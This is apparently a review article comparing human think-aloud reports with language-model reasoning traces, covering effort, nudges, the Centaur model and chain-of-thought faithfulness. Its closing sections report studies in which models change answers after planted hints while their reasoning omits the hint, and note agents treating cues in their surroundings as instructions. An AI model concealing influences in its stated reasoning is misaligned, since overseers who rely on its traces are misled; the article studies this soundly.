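What people say also depends on the instructions they are given. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of a person thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36, who produces fragments such as "carry the 2" and "one forty four". People asked to explain their thinking to a listener have to fill gaps and find words the listener will understand. They tend to choose more orderly methods and often perform better. Their explanations are easier to read, but describe a different course of thought from the one they would have followed if they had only been thinking aloud.

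Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested whether talking changes how people think. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and 60 people play without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group took an average of 125 seconds and solved 49 per cent, compared with 118 seconds and 53 per cent for the other group. The difference in solve rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy on each problem had a correlation of 0.79 between the two groups, compared with 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. Talking seems to slow people down a little without changing which problems they find difficult, though this comparison would not detect a change of method that left difficulty the same. Of the 6,400 think-aloud recordings, 1,240 contained nothing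 relevant to the task.

A model's trace differs from a person's spoken thoughts because training shapes the text directly, by having the model imitate worked reasoning, by rewarding correct answers, or both. The model also reads its trace back as it writes, whereas a person can think without speaking. Like people, models leave steps out, and a model can add 3 and 4 without writing anything down. But what it writes depends on its training, not on the limits of human short-term memory. People's reports don't fully reveal their thinking either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that the brain works in parallel but gives us a sequential account of our thoughts. Only interventions can settle whether a trace causes the model's answer.

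### A model playing a chemistry student

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether a model produces something closer to human thinking aloud when asked to. They used 630 utterances from ten students who had worked through chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a student's latest utterance and asked it to act as a novice and produce the next one. In a second condition, the prompt also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

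GPT-4.1's versions were much longer and smoother than the students' own. After a student had said only "Two atoms", it wrote out a solution to the whole problem. Borchers and colleagues turned each utterance into a numerical vector representing its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. GPT-4.1's continuations were more similar to what had come before than the students' were, by 0.22 with the short prompt and 0.44 with the long one. The extra context in the long prompt only slightly increased their similarity to what the students actually said next, from 0.16 to 0.19.

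GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students, who got about 36 per cent of steps right. Its predictions averaged 69 per cent with the short prompt and 83 per cent with the long one. Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from polished, expert solutions and lack the memory limits that break up a novice's speech. They deliberately kept the prompts minimal, so a fuller description of novices' mistakes, or training on real transcripts, might produce a better imitation.

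The text a reasoning model writes while working on a problem can be hard to follow. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 per kind. The traces answered questions about events that overlapped in time. Those from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for how easy they were to understand and predict, while traces that a conventional program had generated to be correct scored between 4.5 and 4.9. Readers also rated the DeepSeek-R1 traces as far more mentally demanding, at 4.65 against 2.31. Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on each kind of trace, three of the four were most accurate after training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces.

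Text that helps a model learn can therefore be hard for people to read. This does not show that the traces are unlike human thought, because Bhambri and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate transcripts of people thinking aloud. The fragments someone says while multiplying 24 by 36 might well have scored badly too.

### The same 28 elements in people and models

The largest comparison of the two kinds of record is by Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew up a list of 28 cognitive elements from psychological research, in four groups:

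- properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence;
- metacognitive controls, such as self-awareness and evaluating one's progress;
- ways of organising knowledge, such as in sequence or as a hierarchy;
- operations, such as verification, backtracking and forward chaining, which is reasoning step by step from known facts towards a goal.

GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element across the whole trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

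The full collection has 192,212 traces from 18 sources: 16 text models, one audio model and a curated set of image problems with ready-made traces. The direct comparison with people is much smaller. It uses 30 problems: ten calculations set in a story, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases with no single right answer. The 236 paid participants produced 1,346 think-aloud traces, and 15 of the text models produced one trace per problem, 450 in all. These are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the best current systems. Six of them were made by training other models on DeepSeek-R1's output, so agreement among the 15 is weaker evidence than it looks.

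Every element in the human traces also appeared in the models' traces. After a correction for length, 25 of the 28 elements scored higher in the models' traces, and sequential organisation, which means putting steps in order, scored 67 per cent higher. People scored 22 per cent higher (0.62 against 0.51) on context awareness, which covers attention to one's circumstances and to other people, and 7.5 per cent higher (0.86 against 0.80) on self-awareness, which covers judging one's own knowledge and abilities. Both gaps are small on the two-point scale.

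These averages combine right and wrong answers in very different proportions. GPT-4.1, which also did the marking, judged about 62 per cent of the human answers wrong. The published averages imply a figure of roughly 20 per cent for the models. Most elements score higher when the answer is right, so some of the models' lead comes from their having been right more often. Separating the two outcomes changes the picture:

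| Element (mean score, 0 to 2) | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Sequential organisation | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.89 | 1.56 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Context awareness | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

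Among right answers, the models' lead in sequential organisation shrinks from 67 to 26 per cent. People's overall lead in self-awareness comes entirely from wrong answers. However, GPT-4.1 counted an answer as wrong if it was worse than a reference answer. For an open-ended case, this is a judgement of quality, and GPT-4.1 may have marked a rambling spoken answer more harshly than a written one.

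### One friendship problem, two traces

One of the diagnosis problems concerns a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. The friend is attentive in person and active on social media, and says they are bad at texting. Other friends reply within hours. The solver takes the position of the person who feels hurt, and has to work out what is happening and what to do about it.

One participant answered in 285 words. They attributed the problem to different communication styles rather than a lack of care, and pointed to the contrast between the friend's behaviour in person and by text. They then explained that it hurt because quick replies were how they stayed connected and felt reassured. They suggested an honest, calm conversation and, if the hurt persisted, considering whether the friendship met their emotional needs.

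Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, wrote 744 words and reached the same diagnosis. It began by restating the task, broke down the situation that "the user described", and picked out the same contrast between texting and meeting in person. GPT-4.1 marked goal management, decomposition and selective attention in the excerpt of Olmo's reasoning that Kargupta and colleagues print. It marked selective attention, context awareness, self-awareness and evaluation in the participant's excerpt.

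The main difference is that the participant answered as the hurt friend and could draw on experience of real friendships, while the model treated the story as someone else's. In the participant's answer, the self-awareness label covers remarks about feelings and needs, although its official definition is about knowledge, ability and whether a task can be solved. People's higher self-awareness score may therefore partly reflect problems that invite them to talk about themselves, rather than closer monitoring of their own reasoning.

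### Whether the coder, the length or the medium explains the gap

GPT-4.1 imitated chemistry students poorly, so it may also have trouble interpreting hesitant speech. Kargupta and colleagues refined GPT-4.1's instructions over several rounds, using two human annotators' scores for an earlier set of transcripts from 18 people. They do not report how often GPT-4.1 agreed with human coders on the traces in the main comparison.

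Wurgaft and colleagues did measure agreement between language models and human coders on their own task, which was to turn each transcript into a graph of the arithmetic the participant had tried. All seven models agreed less with the two human coders than the coders did with each other, though the best models came fairly close. Deciding whether a remark shows "conceptual processing" takes more judgement than recording that someone multiplied 6 by 4. Random errors would only make the difference between people and models look smaller, but if GPT-4.1 detects elements more easily in fluent prose, its errors could have produced some of the models' lead.

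Length is a second possible explanation, since the median model trace had 475 words and the median human trace 326. Kargupta and colleagues adjusted each score *s* for a trace of *w* words as follows:

*s*′ = *s* × log 368 / log *w*

Here 368 is the median length of all the traces. In the friendship example, a score of 2 becomes 1.79 for the model's 744 words and 2.09 for the participant's 285. The adjustment removes the effect of length completely only if the total score is proportional to log *w*. Kargupta and colleagues show only that each doubling in the length of human traces adds a similar amount to the total, so some of the models' lead may still be due to length. Length is less likely to explain the two elements on which people scored higher, because people said less than the models.

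The difference between speech and text is harder to correct for. If people don't say practised steps aloud, their transcripts will contain fewer elements than the thinking behind them, as Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge. The models write in complete sentences, which is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon found that explaining makes people more orderly too. A fairer comparison would include people who wrote out their reasoning or explained it to someone.

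The models' higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they reason differently from people. Comparing easy and hard problems within each group is more reliable, because people speak and models write in both cases.

### Failing traces and open-ended problems

People spoke much less coherently when they got a problem wrong, scoring 1.02 for logical coherence compared with 1.81 when they got it right. Metacognition made up 25 per cent of the scored elements in their wrong answers and 17 per cent in their right ones. Some participants remarked that they were not good at this type of problem. The models' wrong answers were nearly as coherent as their right ones, but showed far less verification (0.21 compared with 0.79) and less self-awareness.

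A reader might therefore realise from a transcript that a person is struggling, but in a model's trace the reader would have to notice that checks were missing. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models produce locally consistent text by default, so the text can read coherently even when the reasoning has failed. The figures do not show whether the lack of checking caused the errors, since some problems may be harder both to solve and to check.

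The two groups also responded differently as problems became more open-ended. The figures below are the estimated changes in score from the story problems to the open-ended cases:

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

The models checked their work much less when there was no calculation to repeat, while people kept monitoring their reasoning at close to the same level. Kargupta and colleagues link this to training that rewards models for answers a program can verify. People scored lower on verification and evaluation to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. That cannot explain the other two rows, where people and models moved in opposite directions. This is the study's best evidence that the two groups control their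 reasoning differently, at least for models of this generation.

### Representing a problem before solving it

Experienced physicists tend to work out which principles a problem involves before they start on a solution, while novices go by its surface features. Kargupta and colleagues looked for a similar difference in the order of elements within traces. They recorded whether each marked passage followed another, lay inside it or covered nearly the same text. From these links they built two sequences of up to seven elements for each type of problem, one using the most common links and the other using those most strongly associated with right answers.

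In the large collection, the successful sequence for both algorithmic and diagnosis problems began with selective attention, or picking out the details that matter. The typical trace instead began with forward chaining, which came first in 36 per cent of algorithmic traces and 45 per cent of diagnosis traces. In the friendship problem, this would mean reasoning towards an explanation before deciding which of the friend's habits needed explaining.

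This contrast is mainly between typical and successful model traces, and it is weaker evidence of how models differ from people. On the 30 shared problems, the successful sequences from models and people had five of their seven elements in common. Both began with forward chaining on story problems, where the relevant quantities are usually plain, and both had selective attention among their first two elements on the other types. On open-ended cases, even the typical model sequence included selective attention near the start. The models' tendency to start solving too early therefore depends on the type of problem, and where it occurs, it resembles the behaviour of human novices more than anything peculiar to machines.

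### Skills that models have but do not use

If successful traces follow a different order, telling a model to follow that order might improve its answers. Kargupta and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful sequence for each problem type into instructions, which they placed in the prompt. The first instruction for dilemmas, for example, is to identify the goals or obligations that cannot all be met. The researchers tested 15 models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Each model had originally got half of its problems right and half wrong.

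On average, the five strongest models improved from 59.0 to 64.3 per cent, the middle five hardly changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 percentage points. The strongest models improved most on dilemmas, by 18.8 points. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the smallest models, lost 13.1 points, but the model with the biggest overall gain, 9.1 points, was in the middle group. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that weak models struggle to follow a plan with several phases while also solving the problem.

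Two features of the experiment make the gains harder to interpret. The researchers compared the instructions with no instructions but did not test equally long advice in a different order, so the order itself may not be what helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also the reference answers for problems without a checkable solution, so the guided models may have scored better on dilemmas partly because the instructions led them towards the kind of answer Claude would give.

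The instructions did not change the models' weights or contain any answers, so the strong models must already have been able to carry out the steps they often left out. An ordinary trace can therefore understate what a model can do. People's speech can likewise understate their abilities, because they leave out steps they perform without effort. But writing out the missing steps improved the models' answers, so the unguided models were either not performing those steps silently or not performing them well enough.

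The solver also did not have to classify the problem or choose an approach, because another model had already classified it and the prompt specified which approach to take and in what order. A person thinking aloud about a friend's slow replies has to do both without such help. The experiment shows that capable models can follow a good strategy when they are given one, but Kargupta and colleagues found that they often fail to choose one for themselves.

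## Effort, choices and biases compared with human data

The time a person takes to solve a problem gives a clue to the steps involved, as in Sternberg's memory experiments, even if the person doesn't describe them. Biases also give clues, because a mental shortcut causes errors in particular kinds of cases. Someone who always keeps the pension fund their employer has pre-selected, whether it is good or bad, is probably not comparing funds.

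But two systems can also show the same pattern because they face the same task. A bicycle courier and a van courier both take longer over longer routes, so their delivery times will correlate closely. Hills and traffic jams reveal more about how the two differ, since hills mostly slow the bicycle and jams mostly slow the van. Davidson (2026) applies this reasoning to models in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, arguing that systems that work differently inside can still divide their effort in similar ways if each adapts to the task.

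### Reasoning tokens and response times

Most of this research builds on a 2025 PNAS study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, which gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem. As MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, the researchers timed the people to the millisecond but counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware. The problems included arithmetic, syllogisms, intuitive judgements and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For both people and models, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most.

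Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main correlations between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human times: an average of 0.57 on problems of the same kind, and 0.97 when each kind of problem is reduced to a single average. The higher figure is weaker evidence because it rests on seven points, and any competent solver would probably find ARC puzzles more work than sums. The lower figure is more informative, and means that token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in human times among problems of one kind, such as syllogisms. According to MIT News, De Varda and Fedorenko regard this as one way the models think like people, but they leave open whether models and people use similar representations.

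In a letter to PNAS, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote before answering, and in one condition removed the reasoning trace altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On a set of 12 additions using one-digit and two-digit numbers, people took longer when the numbers had two digits, but the model wrote about the same amount for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers train these models on examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern without doing any extra work.

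In their replies, de Varda and colleagues defended the correlation as a fact about the "rational" level, which is close to Marr's computational level. On this reading, people and models both use more effort where a sensible solver would need to. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't support any claim that people and models take the same steps.

Hu and Wang then tested whether the match with people depends on a model's effort setting. They ran two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks. The average match was almost identical at the three settings (0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on a transformed correlation scale). They conclude that a model learns in training how to divide its tokens among problems, and that the setting only caps the total. However, the setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces and had only a modest effect on length in the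 other tasks. As they acknowledge, an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the traces did not change, and their statistical tests were inconclusive.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, for example with and without a carry. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that barely differed. They also found a more specific parallel. Carrying slowed people down when the sum was in digits but had no reliable effect when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference. A general habit of writing more on hard-looking problems would not obviously produce that pattern. These findings may conflict with Vankov's results on 12 sums because Hu and Wang's test was more sensitive. They used 168 problems and counted any difference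 in the right direction, however small.

Hu and Wang also cite evidence against the idea that models only copy the length of their training examples. In earlier work, Hu and other colleagues studied smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning traces of larger ones. The larger models, trained by rewarding correct answers, had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but their correlation was only 0.34. If copying explained the match, the correlation should have fallen less, unless the smaller models copied poorly.

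### Item length, offensive posts and invented words

Longer problems take people longer to read and may also draw longer reasoning traces from models. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people chose between two explanations of a short story. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Item length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. Arthur therefore estimated the response time and token count that each item's length would predict, subtracted these from the actual values, and correlated the remainders.

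All seven reasoning models still matched people to some degree, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, reached 0.20. This was not reliably lower than the 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, so the match may not depend much on reasoning training. Averaging many runs of a model raised the correlation, from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B, which suggests that single traces are noisy measures of difficulty.

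Arthur found that people and models also tended to fail on the same items. People chose correctly 82.5 per cent of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8 per cent of the time on items it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning instead of recalling answers. But the second figure is close to the 50 per cent that people would have scored by guessing. The dataset's makers had kept the pairs of explanations hardest to tell apart, and some of the official answers may be debatable.

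Davidson controlled difficulty directly, in a task with no correct answers. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a policy on hate speech. Six models judged the same pairs. The choice was easy if only one post contained a racist slur, but if both contained the same slur, people and models had to consider other details, such as the topic and the replies. People took about 31 per cent longer over pairs with matching language, and the models wrote between 51 and 306 per cent more tokens.

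For single decisions, the correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens models wrote was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each pairing of language types, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, because averaging removes the effects of slow readers and wandering attention. The same types of comparison are therefore hard for people and models, but the length of a model's reasoning trace is a poor guide to how long a particular person will take over a particular pair. The models' training mostly rewards answers that a program can check, so it is unlikely to have taught them how much to write about these posts. Davidson allows that they may have learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons in general. A task like this can also produce a match by itself, because any system that notices slurs can easily decide between two posts when only one contains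 a slur.

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models on pseudowords, which are invented strings that obey a language's spelling patterns, such as *mesetta* in Italian. In the first experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords seemed closer to it in meaning. In the second, another 60 people matched a pseudoword to one of two real words. People and models start from different material in this task. People can use familiar parts of words, such as the diminutive ending *-etta*, whereas a model receives the string in tokens, which may not keep such a part whole. GPT-4o's tokens happen to preserve *-etta*, but they split *silargloipe* into four pieces with no recognisable Italian meaning.

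The two reasoning models in the study, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed no consistent relation between their token counts and how difficult people found an item. When the options were pseudowords, the models also agreed with individual participants no more often than chance. fastText, a much simpler program that builds meanings from overlapping sequences of letters, agreed with participants 66 per cent of the time. The result on effort needs some caution, because o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on only 16 to 32 per cent of items, and coin tosses would do so on 25 per cent. If the model was mostly guessing, its token count is unlikely to have tracked difficulty.

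### Effort in the wrong places

A correlation across problems can hide differences within each problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the PNAS study's data on ARC puzzles. Models produced longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while the models' traces tended to be longer when they failed.

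One explanation is that people give up on a puzzle when they see no progress, while a model carries on. People's edits to the grid only partly support this. The fastest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so some people gave up quickly and others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed traces contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length.

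Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang could compare models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it, but could not compare one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. The pattern was also less clear on a relational reasoning task, where each model made only five to eight errors. Even so, knowing when to stop is part of reasoning, and the earlier correlations could not have shown this difference.

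Problems with two parts expose another weakness. If two questions have nothing to do with each other, answering both should take about as much work as answering each alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested this with 250 pairs of mathematics questions drawn from different subjects. With *C*(*x*) as the average number of reasoning tokens on question *x*, they measured the departure from simple addition as

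Σ |*C*(*x*₁ and *x*₂) − (*C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂))| ÷ Σ (*C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂)),

summed over all pairs. A model that spends 400 tokens on one question, 600 on the other and 700 on both together would score 0.3 on that pair, where 0 is ideal. None of the ten models they tested came close to adding up properly, including two that other researchers had designed to control the length of their reasoning. In one striking example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result. It was also less accurate on the squaring alone.

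The same models mostly wrote more when a question required more repetitions of one operation, so they do respond to difficulty. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that further training reduced the mismatch by about 40 per cent in a small model and improved its results on six benchmarks. This suggests that the mismatch was a correctable fault in how the model had learned to allocate tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a departure from human reasoning, but they did not time people on the same questions. People's times may not add up perfectly either, since people tire and take breaks. The experiment shows that the models fall short of an efficient solver, but it does not measure how far they are from a human one.

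### How strongly nudges steer people and agents

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any of the options. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), also in PNAS, adapts a game that psychologists had used with people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize, with all the values hidden. The player can reveal values, usually losing two points for each, and then picks a basket and receives its value. The researchers gave 14 models tools to reveal cells and choose baskets, so the models played as simple agents.

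In some rounds the game offered a default basket at the start, which was a fairly good choice on average. People picked that basket 51 per cent of the time when it wasn't offered and 88 per cent of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. In other rounds the game suggested a basket at random. People took the suggestion 35 per cent of the time if it came early and 25 per cent if it came after a first choice. Many models took late suggestions more often than people did, between 42 and 77 per cent of the time.

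Greater suggestibility alone would not explain how the models differed from people. o3 Mini accepted every default but only 7 per cent of late suggestions. When the game made a row other than the most valuable one cheaper to inspect, o3 Mini started there 93 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for people.

Much of this did not show in the scores. When a default was offered, people earned an average of 175 points and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. People reached that score while declining some defaults, whereas several models accepted every default they were offered. Cherep and colleagues found that models often differed more from people in how they searched than in what they earned. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely looked at any values, while GPT-4o Mini uncovered whole rows and columns. Giving the models examples of people playing did little to change this.

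The strongest reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, responded to most of the cues at rates that did not differ reliably from people's. But with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99 per cent of defaults, while at medium effort it accepted fewer than people did, at more than 100 times the cost. If changing a setting can move a model from above the human rate to below it, the model may match people at some point in between without choosing as they do. Limited attention makes it worthwhile for people to accept a decent default, which probably explains some of their sensitivity to nudges, but models don't have that reason. Cherep and colleagues suggest that models may be too ready to treat cues in their surroundings as instructions.

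### People and models on the same map

Choice rates like these don't show which part of a decision differed. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the other three show it half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons temporarily covered, and must then name the biased button.

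At the start, each button has a 25 per cent chance of being the biased one. If the first press, on A, comes up red, Bayes's rule raises the chance for A to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5 per cent. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one each time, and to name the most likely one at the end. A player who does this wins 67.8 per cent of games. The human participants won about 61 per cent, and the best language models did about as well.

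Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have won if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. A player's inference loss is how far its actual win rate fell below this figure, and its sampling loss, which comes from pressing the wrong buttons, is how far this figure fell below perfect play. Longer reasoning reduced eight models' inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Several then drew conclusions at least as well as people. Every model was still worse than people at choosing which button to press next, including GPT-OSS-20B, which used more tokens on those presses than on its final answers.

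They then fitted one set of equations to the choices of people and models alike. One parameter, β, describes memory. When β is positive, evidence from round *u* has a weight at round *t* of

*w* = exp[−β(*t* − *u*)].

With β at 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts 37 per cent as much as the latest press. A β of zero means perfect memory, and a negative β means early evidence outweighs later evidence. Other parameters describe how quickly the player moves from exploring to following the evidence, how firmly the final choice follows belief, whether the player favours particular buttons, and how they allow for covered buttons. Each person or model is a point in the space of these parameters. Longer reasoning moved the models closer to people, mainly in how they turned evidence into a final choice.

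This is more informative than comparing scores because it shows that the remaining difference is in the search for evidence. But the parameters summarise choices, and two different mechanisms can produce the same value of β. For example, a person may forget an early press, while a model with the whole game in its prompt may give too little weight to the early lines. Guiomar and colleagues also found activity inside GPT-OSS-20B that correlates with the quantities in their fitted model, but only an intervention such as activation patching could show that GPT-OSS-20B uses this activity.

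### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on human choices. They collected more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. They then added weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained the added weights to predict each choice.

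The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data. They measured fit by negative log-likelihood, a standard measure that is lower when a model gives higher probability to the choices people actually made. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for individual tasks. This means that Centaur typically gave about 64 per cent probability to the choice a person made, and the specialised models about 57 per cent. Centaur fitted the data better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

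Centaur also predicted choices well when the story in one of its training tasks was changed from spaceships searching planets for treasure to magic carpets. It predicted people's answers better than Llama did in a study of logical reasoning, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. When they let it play one gambling task by itself, it scored about as well as people and explored the uncertain option to a similar degree. Its uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it. These results rule out the idea that Centaur only memorised the experiments in its training data.

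The critics' main example is the digit span test, in which a person hears a list of digits and repeats it. Most people manage about seven. Vankov and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowers and others in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly. Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur as able to simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, which includes digit span.

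Centaur's failure on 256 digits arguably takes little away from its value as a tool for forecasting ordinary experiments, because nobody tests people on lists that long. An explanation of human memory, however, should identify the limit that makes people fail, and so predict failure on lists that nobody has yet tried. A psychologist can work out what ACT-R's retrieval equation implies for a new task, but Centaur's predictions come from 70 billion weights that are about as hard to interpret as the human mind.

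Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a guide for developing theories. Researchers can use it to see how much of people's behaviour is predictable from the information in an experiment, and where a simpler theory misses something. Neither use requires Centaur to work like a person. Its developers trained it to fit human choices, so its close fit is weaker evidence of a human-like process than a similar fit in an ordinary language model would be.

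### Effort and choice on the three grades of evidence

On many of these tasks, models give the same answers as people or earn similar scores, which meets the weakest of the three grades. The evidence on behavioural signatures is mixed. In arithmetic, stories and moderation decisions, problems that are harder for people tend to be harder for models too, but the tasks themselves could produce this pattern more easily than any other signature. The effect of carrying, which appears in digits but not in words, is harder to explain that way and is worth testing on more models. People and models usually differ more when the task leaves more room for different strategies, such as when to give up, which cue to trust and where to look next.

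None of the studies shows that models and people share the same causal organisation. Vankov and colleagues changed the length of a model's trace, but nobody correspondingly changed the time people had for the same problems. An experiment that shortened both step by step could show whether accuracy falls on the same problems and at a similar rate. If time pressure made people less accurate on syllogisms, but a model answered them just as well without a trace, then token counts and response times would measure different things, even if they were strongly correlated.

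## Whether the written reasoning determines the action

GPT-OSS-120B did about as well without its reasoning trace as with it on most of the tasks that Vankov and colleagues set. Researchers call a trace faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition adopted in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A trace can be unfaithful because it has no effect on the answer, like the reasons a manager writes down after choosing a candidate. A trace that does affect the answer can still be unfaithful if it leaves out another influence, such as a suggestion from the user.

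### How to test a trace

In one question, Lanham and colleagues asked a model what percentage of Huhulians, an invented people, have at least four televisions if 30 per cent own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072 and chose 7.2 per cent from five options. The table shows how the main tests apply to this answer.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that counts against the trace |
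|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds to the question that a professor favours 24 per cent | The answer becomes 24 per cent, and the trace doesn't mention the professor |
| Truncation | Stops the trace after its first sentence and asks for an answer | The answer is still 7.2 per cent |
| Inserted mistake | Changes 24 to 20 in the trace | The answer is still 7.2 per cent |
| Filler text | Replaces the trace with dots | The answer is still 7.2 per cent |
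| Swapped trace | Pastes in reasoning written for different figures | The answer still fits the original figures |

The planted hint tests whether a trace reports an influence, and the other four test whether the answer depends on the trace. An unchanged answer is not conclusive, because a model that can do the sum without writing it down would give the same answer whether or not its written working was accurate. The model also usually goes on writing after an inserted mistake, so it may notice the error and correct it. In the television example it did not. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent.

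### The first results

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models hints by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options. The models changed their answers, but their written reasoning showed no sign of this. Lanham and colleagues changed the written reasoning itself. On school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots removed its benefit, but rewording it did not, so the benefit seemed to come from its content. Larger models relied on written reasoning less on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it.

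*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* replaced the thoughts in ReAct's worked examples with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. GPT-4's success rate on the household games rose from 23 to 37 per cent, and the rates for two versions of GPT-3.5 changed little. But Claude Opus's rate fell from 57 to 30 per cent, so the conclusion that the content of thoughts barely matters did not hold for the best of the four models.

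### Hints and reversed questions

Reasoning models write much longer traces, but these can still leave out information that changed the answer. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25 per cent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39 per cent. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

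Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Some of this variation depends on how acknowledgement is measured, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

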